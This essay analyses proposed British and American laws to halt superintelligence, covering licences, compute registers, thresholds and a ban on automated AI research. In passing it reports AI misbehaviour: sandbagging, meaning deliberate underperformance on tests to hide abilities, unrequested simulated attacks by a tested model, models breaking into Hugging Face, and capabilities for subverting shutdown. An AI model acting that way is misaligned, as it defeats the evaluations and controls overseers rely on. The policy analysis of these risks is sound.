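A charge of reckless development would be easier to prove. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported an experiment that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The gap suggests a material improvement in a precursor skill, although the test measures how readily a model attacks as well as how skilled it is. If the court agreed that the improvement was material, it would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The prosecutor would still have to show that a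 reasonable developer would have stopped.

If OpenAI had done all its work abroad, it would have committed no offence under the draft. The case would then depend on whether anyone else had done a substantial part of the work in Britain, for example by running the model in a British data centre.

Under the American definition, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra exceeds human performance in most domains. Results can conflict even on a single test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Humans can solve all of the puzzles, so the lower score is below human performance and the higher one roughly matches it. Under the sponsors' original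 wording, a prosecutor could have used the higher score as evidence that Astra "matches" people, but the later wording requires more.

A prosecutor could instead try to prove that Astra is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but this would be at least as hard as proving that it meets the British definition. The pause would be much easier to enforce because, according to Stan, it covers systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI continued to develop a model above that threshold, the prosecutor would mainly need records of the computation.

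### Can a law ban something nobody can test for?

Both definitions face a problem Miotti acknowledged, which is that no science exists for measuring how close a system is to superintelligence. Even testing the finished model may not settle the matter, because the House of Lords Library describes the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do. By the time a system had clearly met the British definition, it would necessarily be able to defeat the authorities enforcing the law.

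The uncertainty is also a fairness problem, because people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. A researcher who faces 20 years in prison could reasonably ask which domains count and how much better than a human a system has to be.

The British draft deals with this problem by regulating precursors. Deliberately improving a listed skill would be an offence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had built a superintelligence. Inspectors could visit a developer, run their own tests on its model and forbid the company to record the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if a skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had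 broken no rule.

This makes the law easier to enforce, since testing whether a model can break into a network is much easier than testing whether it could defeat the British state. Secret tests do not fully prevent sandbagging, because a model might still deliberately underperform in them.

The reply also shifts some of the vagueness to the definition of a material improvement. The draft defines this as a meaningful increase in the system's ability, but does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is an untrained model, almost any capable new model would qualify. If it is the developer's previous model, a company could make many small improvements, each of which might seem too minor to count. Comparing new models with the best ones already available would avoid both problems, but the draft does not require this.

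The draft could also ban ordinary progress. Training that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking, so the draft requires precautions against skills that carry over. Someone who thinks superintelligence may be close could reasonably accept losing some useful programming tools, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be giving up a lot for little benefit.

The American pause avoids most of this ambiguity by using a compute threshold, though compute is only a rough proxy for ability. The precursor approach targets dangerous abilities more directly but requires more judgement from officials.

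In Britain, the Home Secretary would make many of those judgements through regulations on precautions, evaluation methods and thresholds. The draft requires the government to publish its evidence, keep the burden on developers proportionate to the risk and review its assessment at least every six months. However, the regulations would take effect unless Parliament voted to reject them, so ministers could decide much of what the ban covers in practice without a vote.

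## How would licences and compute registers work?

A licensing regime requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before it starts work. The regulator can refuse a licence without winning a case in court, whereas enforcing a prohibition requires the state to prove that a developer broke the law. A compute register helps the regulator notice developers who never apply, because it shows who holds or rents enough chips to train a large model.

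### A training run under a licence

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a country that has adopted the licensing rules of *A Narrow Path*. The company needs a training licence because the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It also has to use a licensed data centre. Data centres need a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, and any cluster that can finish the run within months is far faster than that.

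The company first submits an application with the risk and shutdown plans that ControlAI's brief for the United States requires. An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), suggests other requirements a regulator could set before a run begins, such as security strong enough to prevent theft of the model and a record of past safety incidents.

The company also has to make a safety case, an argument that its system is safe enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer usually writes it, an independent party reviews it, and the regulator or the company's board uses it to make a decision. The nuclear industry already works this way, but its engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before anyone builds it. A safety case for an untrained model has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how smaller models behaved after similar training, and on a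 commitment to stop at agreed checkpoints.

The regulator then approves or refuses the run. ControlAI's brief does not specify how long the decision may take or how strong the evidence must be. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed procedure for an imagined Federal AI Administration. It divides a model's life into five phases: the idea, preparation for training, training, proof of compliance, and the period after release. The regulator has to approve a document or an action at the end of each phase before the company can continue. If a model turned out to be much more capable than its developer had predicted, the regulator could still stop it after training, even though it had approved the application.

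During the run, the regulator needs to know whether the company is training the model it described. One technique, which Keep the Future Human calls attested training, would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used in a run. An inspector could then check the run against the application without relying on the company's own records.

If the company breaks its conditions, the regulator can halt the run and revoke the licence. In extreme cases, *A Narrow Path* would let the regulator dissolve the company and auction its assets. Revoking a licence does not stop the company's computers, and the company may still have its chips and a copy of the model.

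*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to close that gap with digital licences that the chip reads. Each licence permits a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs every licence with a secret key, which lets the chip reject forgeries. If the regulator issued only small allowances, as *Keep the Future Human* suggests, it could switch a model off by withholding the next one. Research on these licences is at an early stage, and anyone who stole the secret key could license as many chips as they liked.

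To get an application licence, which covers products built on the finished model, companies would declare the purpose and economic sector. ControlAI argues that a developer could otherwise get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for any use.

### Approval in the American bill, precautions in the British one

The American bill would first pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. According to Roll Call, those rules would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. MeriTalk reports that the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

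On this description, the department's approval comes at release, which may be too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released them. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a licence for deployment alone may be inadequate if a model could cause large-scale harm, and suggests adding one for development. The American department could achieve much the same by refusing to let a training run begin until it is satisfied with the company's plan, if the final text gives it that power.

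The length of the American pause would depend on how quickly the department could hire people and write rules. A government that disliked the law could end the pause early by writing weak rules, and Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department. Staffing would matter after the pause too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed approval requirement under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which does not exist yet.

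The British bill has no licence, although ControlAI's earlier brief for Britain proposed one. Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions for everyone who develops AI systems. Developers would have to filter training data and make sure that training does not reward behaviour that improves a model's ability in a precursor skill, such as hacking. A developer that takes the precautions can start a training run without approval, but it could still be charged with reckless development if it ignored other warnings.

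Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a precautionary assessment. It must explain how AI development could improve precursor skills, how each precaution would reduce that risk, and why the precautions are adequate together and restrict no more than necessary. A British developer could read this reasoning and challenge it. ControlAI's licensing brief includes no comparable duty, so a developer refused a licence under it might never learn what risk the regulator feared.

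The British approach burdens harmless developers less, since they do not have to wait for permission. But no official has to review a particular plan before the chips start running, and ControlAI's draft does not require developers to announce a run, so the register is the main way for the government to discover one that needs stopping. A Home Secretary who finds out in time can issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity or to stop using particular chips. The minister must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law, or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A suspension notice has no maximum length, whereas an emergency direction expires after six months unless the minister renews it.

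### The British compute register

Under section 12 of the British draft, the Home Secretary first designates some compute providers as regulated. A provider is anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available compute in the United Kingdom, so the term covers chip sellers as well as cloud companies. Only chips and systems designed or configured mainly for AI work count as compute, which leaves out ordinary office computers. The Home Secretary must give priority to providers with a large share of the national supply, publish the list of regulated providers and review it at least once a year.

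Each regulated provider must then record who each customer is, how much compute the customer receives and, as far as the provider knows, what the customer uses it for. The government can ask to see these records at any time. The provider also files regular returns stating its total capacity, any important changes, and the share going to each customer above a percentage set by the Home Secretary. The public can see the list of providers but not their customers.

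Every provider, regulated or not, would have to report any knowledge or suspicion that a customer is using its compute for an offence under the act. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. A cloud company usually knows less about its customers' business than a bank does. It can see how many chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them, but not necessarily what the program is for. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on the warning signs.

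A provider that fails in these duties faces a civil penalty proportionate to the failure, and anyone who deliberately conceals information faces up to two years in prison. The government can use what it learns only to carry out the act or to investigate offences under it, which should reassure companies worried about their commercial secrets.

The draft leaves several gaps:

- A developer that owns its chips might count as a provider, because it "controls" compute, but it has no outside customers to record. It would report its total capacity without clearly having to describe its own training runs.
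- The returns depend on percentages, so a customer of a very large provider could stay out of sight. If the Home Secretary set the limit at 5%, someone renting 4,000 of a provider's 100,000 chips would not appear in the returns.
- A British company could rent chips abroad from a provider with no British business.
- The customer states the purpose, and the provider need only record what it knows.

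The government could close the second gap by setting a limit in FLOP/s as well as a percentage, though the draft mentions only proportions.

Other proposals also rely on compute providers to identify their customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require companies to report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign cloud customers. The customer checks in ControlAI's data-centre licence would cover domestic customers too. The 2025 paper would also require developers to notify the government before a frontier run and share their safety test results, and only developers that accepted oversight would be allowed to train.

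*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A register gives officials a second source for these figures. If a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP but its cloud provider's records show that it rented 10,000 H100s for three months, an inspector has good reason to visit.

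### Where to set the threshold

Aguirre's figure of 10^18 FLOP/s for 1,000 H100 chips is close to their top speed. In real training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, and in that time one chip performs

4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs 10^25 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 3,200 chips. The table gives the same calculation for the main thresholds and two models. The compute figures for the models are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest it had published by September 2025.

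| Training run (FLOP) | What it marks | H100 chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring under Scher and colleagues' agreement | about 3 |
| 10^24 | Ban under the same agreement | about 320 |
| 10^25 | ControlAI's licence; Aguirre's register; extra duties in the EU; pause in the American bill | about 3,200 |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | about 6,400 |
| 10^26 | Threshold in the 2023 American executive order | about 32,000 |
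| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | about 160,000 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's ban | about 320,000 |

A university laboratory with three H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' lower threshold in three months, while only a handful of companies could reach Aguirre's cap. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with 20 times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow and twice the amount at which ControlAI would require a licence.

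Aguirre's cap may not be far above today's models. According to the United Nations, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP about six months later. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates exist for only some models. A regulator would need the register to find out how large current runs are before it could set a sensible cap.

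### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a fixed threshold goes out of date. Suppose that a certain dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, and that this is also the licensing threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of three each year, the same ability takes 10^25 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. At a factor of six, it takes 10^25 ÷ 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 90 H100s could complete in 90 days. That is just below the size at which ControlAI would license a data centre, so a developer could acquire the ability without any licence.

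The problem is worse for a plan meant to last 20 years. Even if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would improve about 3,300-fold over that time, and an ability that now takes 3,200 chips would take one.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time, because cheaper chips let ordinary companies exceed it with models that are no longer close to the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that a compute threshold places little burden on industry because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do so only once or twice a year. This holds for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, but the argument gets weaker every year unless officials raise the threshold, and raising it exempts the more efficient models that they are worried about.

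A regulator could lower the threshold instead, as Aguirre suggests. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, it would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in four years. About 40 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, so the regulator would have to license hundreds or thousands of small developers.

Scher and colleagues would try to slow the improvement itself by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their agreement, would also restrict research into better methods of distributed training, which would make the threshold less effective. If the restrictions worked, a low fixed limit might remain effective for many years. But governments can count chips far more easily than they can discover an idea worked out by a few researchers, and a national ban would not stop researchers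 abroad from publishing the same idea.

Some researchers would drop the compute threshold as the main trigger. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that regulators should look at the company rather than the model, for example at its annual spending on AI research or compute. A large developer would then remain under supervision even if its next dangerous model were cheap to train, but a small company that copied the cheap method would not be covered.

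*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a necessary compromise between the risk regulators care about and what they can measure. A compute threshold is attractive because companies can work out for themselves whether it applies to them. In an example from ARI, a law combines a compute threshold with a spending threshold. An imaginary developer, Unicorn, plans a run about four times the compute threshold and spent well over $100 million on training in the previous year, so its engineers and lawyers can see that the law applies without waiting for an official to decide. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so the best arrangement is probably to use a compute threshold to decide who has to apply, and then tests to decide who gets approval. ControlAI's brief partly does this, since it would cover models above certain scores on general intelligence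 tests as well as those above the compute threshold.

### Reasoning at run time

A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses when it works through a problem in many steps before replying. Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This comes after pre-training, the large first stage in which the model learns from text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that multi-step reasoning and reinforcement learning have both grown in importance, and gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went out of date.

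Whether a developer needs a licence therefore depends on which compute the law counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting mainly pre-training, because it follows well-understood patterns and later improvements are hard to measure. Under that rule, if the licensing threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer could use 8 × 10^24 for pre-training and another 8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning without a licence. If both stages counted, the total of 1.6 × 10^25 would require one.

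Aguirre proposes a broader accounting method in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. It starts from a model's output and counts every computation that could have changed that output, including reinforcement learning and the compute an older model used to write training examples for the new one. This method is fairer but much harder to carry out, because the developer would need records of everything that went into the model, including material from other companies.

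To limit compute at run time, Aguirre relies on a separate speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. By his figure for the H100, a model would reach it only by running on about 100,000 chips at once, so the limit would affect only extreme uses of compute. *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing systems, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. This is less reassuring if more compute could make a current model dangerous. Chip licences would help because they limit the total work a chip can do, whether in training or running a model.

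### Distributed training

A developer could also try to avoid notice by dividing a run among many small clusters connected over the internet. With 3,200 chips spread over 33 sites, each site would have fewer than 100 H100s and would not need ControlAI's data-centre licence. The developer would still need a training licence for the combined run, but no licensed data centre would be involved, so nobody would check the developer's identity or track its hardware.

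Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange updates throughout training, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Better methods for training this way would reduce that disadvantage, so *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research on them.

It would also move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices on the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden run. This would be much more thorough than a register but far more intrusive, and one country could do it only for chips on its own territory. A cheaper national measure would be to add up the compute that each customer rents from all providers. The British government could do this by requesting customer records from every regulated provider, but it would need to know which customers to look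 for, and a customer could rent under several company names.

### Regulators and political pressure

A licensing regime gives a few officials power over some of the world's richest companies, which have a strong incentive to influence them. ControlAI's American brief proposes an independent commission to guard against this. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. A separate AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

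The brief also suggests funding the regulator with fees from the companies it supervises, as the US does for drug regulation. This would spare it yearly fights over its budget, but it seems risky in an industry with about five frontier developers. If they paid equal fees, the regulator would lose about a fifth of its budget whenever it shut one of them down. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator from general taxation or by setting the fees in advance for several years.

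The British bill gives most of the power to the Home Secretary, an elected politician whose government may want AI investment. The Home Secretary must keep a register but "may" decide which providers go on it, so an unenthusiastic government could keep it nearly empty. But the draft protects the register against later lobbying, because the minister can add a provider by giving notice but can remove one only if Parliament votes for it.

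Regulators probably cannot be independent on the American model in some important countries. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local governments often have their own reasons to protect a successful company. During an air pollution campaign in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect local industry, and stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A Chinese licensing office could face the same pressure from a city proud of its AI laboratory.

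A regulator can be competent without being independent, and outsiders can check its work. China's nuclear safety bodies sit inside ministries that the Party controls, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects Chinese nuclear sites. A national register would give such inspectors records to compare with what they find. Without outside checks, foreign governments would have little reason to believe that another country's licensing system worked as claimed.

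### Limiting compute without a licence

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March as S. 4214, would ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law (Section 3). The ban has no exceptions, so nobody could apply for permission.

A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also count if it had a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either delivered at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or used liquid cooling. A scientific supercomputer with liquid cooling could meet the second test, so the bill might stop some projects that have nothing to do with AI.

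The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to review and approve AI products before release, as under a licensing regime. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and nearby communities would have the power to reject them. Construction would remain illegal until Congress had met all of these conditions, even though the first alone might satisfy someone who cares only about superintelligence. A separate section would restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

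The bill also contains a limited kind of register. The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, financing, noise, wages and other details. The secretary could verify the information with subpoenas and inspections. The reports would not have to state how many chips a site has or who rents them. An analyst could roughly estimate the number of chips from the energy figures, but could not tell whether they were training a new model.

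The moratorium would limit the growth of compute but not its use. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, an existing 20-megawatt site could power about 14,000 of them. At the speed used above, these would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three weeks. The bill would not prevent that run, and the same site could produce increasingly capable models as developers learned to train them more efficiently.

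## How would a ban on recursive self-improvement work?

Limits on chips leave developers free to look for better training methods, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. Halt plans therefore add a ban on recursive self-improvement. The main difficulty is writing a rule that does not criminalize programmers who use AI to write code.

### Why halt plans target AI research

People still direct most AI research, so progress depends partly on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. If an AI system could do their job, a company could run thousands of copies day and night to build the system's successor. A 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called automating research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability.

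ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted to the White House, argues that AI companies intend to hand much of their research to AI systems as soon as they can, and that no company or country would control what happened next. According to starship006, the ban in *A Narrow Path* is meant to keep the feedback loop slow enough for people to understand and supervise, and to protect the plan's other limits.

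Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes part of this picture. It argues that a goal-seeking AI system would have a reason not to build a more capable successor, because the successor might not share its goals, which is the same problem its own makers face. Salib concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument gives reason to doubt that an AI system would start improving itself unprompted, but it is much less reassuring when a company instructs its systems to do the research, unless the systems refuse.

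### How much AI research AI systems already do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures, but they measure different things.

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its products and tools in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who came up with the ideas, and a person may have decided what every piece of code should do.

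In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure is closer to what the halt plans are meant to prevent, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so a systematic error in the models' ratings would distort the trend.

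OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can follow human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set the company's priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

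The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and outsiders can't fully check them. The companies also have mixed motives, since rapid automation impresses investors but alarms lawmakers. Even so, the figures weaken one of starship006's objections from October 2024, that an accidental explosion in capabilities was too controversial a threat to justify such a costly rule. That threat is still controversial, but companies are now deliberately building the first part of the self-improvement loop.

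### The rule in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* would forbid any AI system from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A language model could not train itself by adjusting its own parameters, but an AI assistant could still write trivial functions or correct typing errors.

Most programming falls between those examples. starship006 points out that many programmers now edit functions that an AI assistant wrote, and that nobody can say when this help becomes major. His example is code that searches for the best settings for a training run. He considers this code trivial, but a regulator might not.

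The plan's defence is that the rule applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by human programmers. A reader pointed out, correctly, that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The limit exempts older kinds of software but not the AI assistants that programmers use. AI writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, a role that is hard to describe as minor, so the rule would force an immediate change in how the company works.

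### The British offence

ControlAI's later draft for the British Parliament avoids some of this trouble because it depends on who makes the decisions, not on how much work the AI system does. Section 6 defines automated AI research and development as the objective of enabling AI systems to do such work "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". The work includes choosing research questions, designing and training models, generating training data, designing the feedback that models learn from, running whole research projects, and designing or manufacturing specialised AI hardware.

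An AI system acts with material autonomy if both of these conditions hold:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved them before each material stage.

Section 14 makes it an offence to engage in these activities intentionally, with the same maximum penalties as for developing superintelligence. The definition is based on the objective of the research, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the research succeeded. Section 7 treats automated AI research as a way of facilitating superintelligence, so a developer who ran such research recklessly could be guilty of the main development offence.

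The draft requires human approval without defining it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a red line that international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The British test is looser than the red line because a person only has to specify or approve the work, not assist with it. A manager who clicks "approve" on a plan without reading it might satisfy the test. The draft's definition of precursor skills such as hacking already disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and Parliament could add the same words to section 6.

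Section 6 has other faults. Its definition of material autonomy refers to the wrong subsection, an error a court would probably overlook. The clause that requires Parliament's approval for further banned research goals contains a wrong reference too. Read literally, it would let the Home Secretary add goals by regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. The ban on automated AI research depends on the Home Secretary naming such research in regulations, which the draft requires but sets no deadline for.

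### The American bill

In a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar said the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Neither the release's list of provisions nor the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar includes a separate ban on automated AI research. Under both descriptions, a new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the examples given are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions systems that can modify their own functions, which is a different ability because a model can design its successor without changing itself.

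Casar's phrase covers what a model can do, while the British offence covers what people do with it. A ban on the ability would apply to a model capable of AI research even if customers only used it to write tax software. Removing the ability would also be difficult, because AI research uses the same programming and mathematical skills that make a model useful for other work.

The American pause would cover part of the gap by stopping the development of models above its compute threshold, whether people or AI systems did the research. It would not cover agents experimenting on smaller models, and methods discovered on a small model often work on a large one.

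### Three cases under the British test

Suppose each of these happens in Britain, at a company that wants to build better AI models, after the Home Secretary has made the necessary regulations.

**A programmer accepts AI-written code.** An engineer asks an assistant for a function that loads training data faster, reads the result and adds it to the company's code. This is not an offence. The assistant influenced the design a little, but the engineer specified the task in advance and approved the code before anyone used it. It would still be legal if the assistant wrote 80% of the company's code, provided that people decided what to build and approved each stage. An engineer who told an assistant to "make training cheaper" and accepted thousands of unread lines would be closer to the third case.

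**An agent runs experiments that a person designed.** A researcher chooses three training methods and tells an agent to test each on a small model and report the results. The agent carries out a whole research workflow, which is on the draft's list. This is not an offence either, because the researcher specified the objective and the methods.

The answer could change during the work. If all three methods did badly and the agent invented and tested a fourth, it would have chosen a method that nobody had approved. One such episode would probably not count as research "to a substantial extent", and the researcher would not have intended it. If agents did this every night and the company let them continue, a prosecutor could argue that the company intended the result or was at least reckless.

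**An agent chooses its own experiments.** The company tells an agent to reduce the cost of training by 10%. For three weeks, the agent forms hypotheses, tests them, studies the results and decides what to try next. This would be an offence because, although a person set the goal, the agent chose the agenda and methods and nobody approved them before each stage. It would probably become lawful if a researcher approved the agent's plan each morning before it continued.

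OpenAI's intern, as the company describes it, resembles the second case. Anthropic's 26% is harder to classify because it depends on whether staff approve the research in advance or review it afterwards. Pursuing OpenAI's 2028 target in Britain might already be an offence, since section 14 covers the objective. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably reply that people will approve each stage.

Under this test, a company could obey the law and still speed up its research a great deal. Suppose that people spend 10 days of a 100-day project deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI systems did everything else almost instantly, the project would take about 10 days. In general, if *h* is the share of the original time that people still have to spend, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ *h*, which is 10 times when *h* is 10% and 50 times when *h* is 2%. Real gains would be smaller because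 experiments have to wait for computing power, but they could still be large.

Large numbers of agents would also strain the people approving their work. If 1,000 agents each finished an experiment every hour, they would produce 24,000 results a day. At five minutes per approval, checking the next experiments would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts. A company would much prefer to approve experiments in large batches. Whether that is lawful depends on what counts as a "material stage", which the draft does not define.

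### How the government could find out

A compute register would reveal little about whether a developer was complying with the ban, since AI agents can do research on the same chips that serve customers. Officials would need evidence of who made which research decisions, and when.

Automated research can leave better evidence than human research, because an AI agent's operator can record every command the agent issues. An inspector could compare the time of each approval with the time the experiment began. But the draft does not require developers to keep such records. The Home Secretary can order a company to preserve information it already holds, which does not help if the company never recorded it. A duty to log each plan, who approved it and when would make the offence much easier to prove.

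Under the draft, inspectors could visit developers with monitoring duties, even without suspecting them of a crime. They could also visit anyone the Home Secretary has reasonable grounds to suspect of automated AI research. They could copy records and demand explanations, but they could not enter premises used mainly as a private home. Someone could start a thousand agents from a laptop at home, although the records would probably be on a cloud company's servers.

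Whistle-blowers may be the best source of information, because the people who approve experiments know whether they read the plans. The draft would require the Home Secretary to set up anonymous reporting channels and to make retaliation a crime. Someone who reports another person's offence before coming under investigation could also face reduced liability.

The promised immunity for whistle-blowers, however, covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part of the bill on enforcement, and the ban on automated AI research is in the previous part. Read literally, the bill would not protect an engineer who reported research he had helped to run from prosecution for breaking the ban. The act would also come into force three months after becoming law, while the minister would have six months to write the whistle-blowing rules. The minister could avoid this gap in timing by writing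 the rules before naming automated AI research in regulations.

### Ordinary software work

starship006 thinks that any boundary between major and minor contributions will be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and that laboratories will push against it because it interferes with research, their main activity. The British test answers part of this objection, since it leaves the first of the three cases alone.

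The ban also covers work that has little to do with superintelligence, because the draft's definition of an AI system is broad and has no minimum size. For example, a bank might use an agent to redesign, retrain and test its fraud detector every night as criminals change their methods, with nobody approving each new version. On a literal reading, the detector is an AI system and the bank's managers are committing a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

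The drafters could reply that, by definition, achieving a banned objective must make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, and retraining a fraud detector does not. A court might accept this, but the bank would have to rely on that interpretation, because the draft names automated AI research as a whole and has no exception for narrow systems. An exemption for small models would protect the bank, but also a frontier company that tested new training methods on small models first. An exemption for systems with one narrow purpose seems safer.

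The drafters could also cite Anthropic's attempt to draw the line. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it planned to make the model less effective at helping with frontier AI research. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and to leave the vast majority of coding work alone. If that estimate is right, ordinary programming and frontier AI research are easier to separate than the critics suggest. But the estimate covers customer requests, and frontier research would make up a much larger share of the work within an AI company, where the ban matters most.

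The episode also shows that such limits can be unpopular. Fable 5 would have given worse answers without telling the user, and Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies about chip design. Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread criticism.

The British draft's ban has no exception for AI systems that study how to make other AI systems safe, so people would have to approve each material stage of that work. Plan A relies on very capable AI to do this research before anyone builds superintelligence. People who fear a runaway process may think the delay worthwhile, especially since research on controlling AI systems can also make them more capable. But those who think human researchers are too slow to solve the safety problem would see the ban as removing the best chance of a solution.

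### Narrower rules

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage. Howard was suggesting what companies that want to slow self-improvement should accept, though he does not want to slow it himself.

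Howard's conclusion does not follow, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the frontier would advance. The rule would then bind the new leader, and the former leader could use the new model to overtake it. The rule might keep the race close, but it would not halt it. The AI Futures Project has proposed allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research. This would slow every company, but officials would still have to check what each company used its models for.

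The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published 23 policy ideas for dealing with the risks of automated AI research. According to Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 468*, they are meant to be "low-regret" and would help governments move computing power and talent towards running existing models and building new applications. They would also speed up research that makes further automation safer. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in keeping automated research legal.

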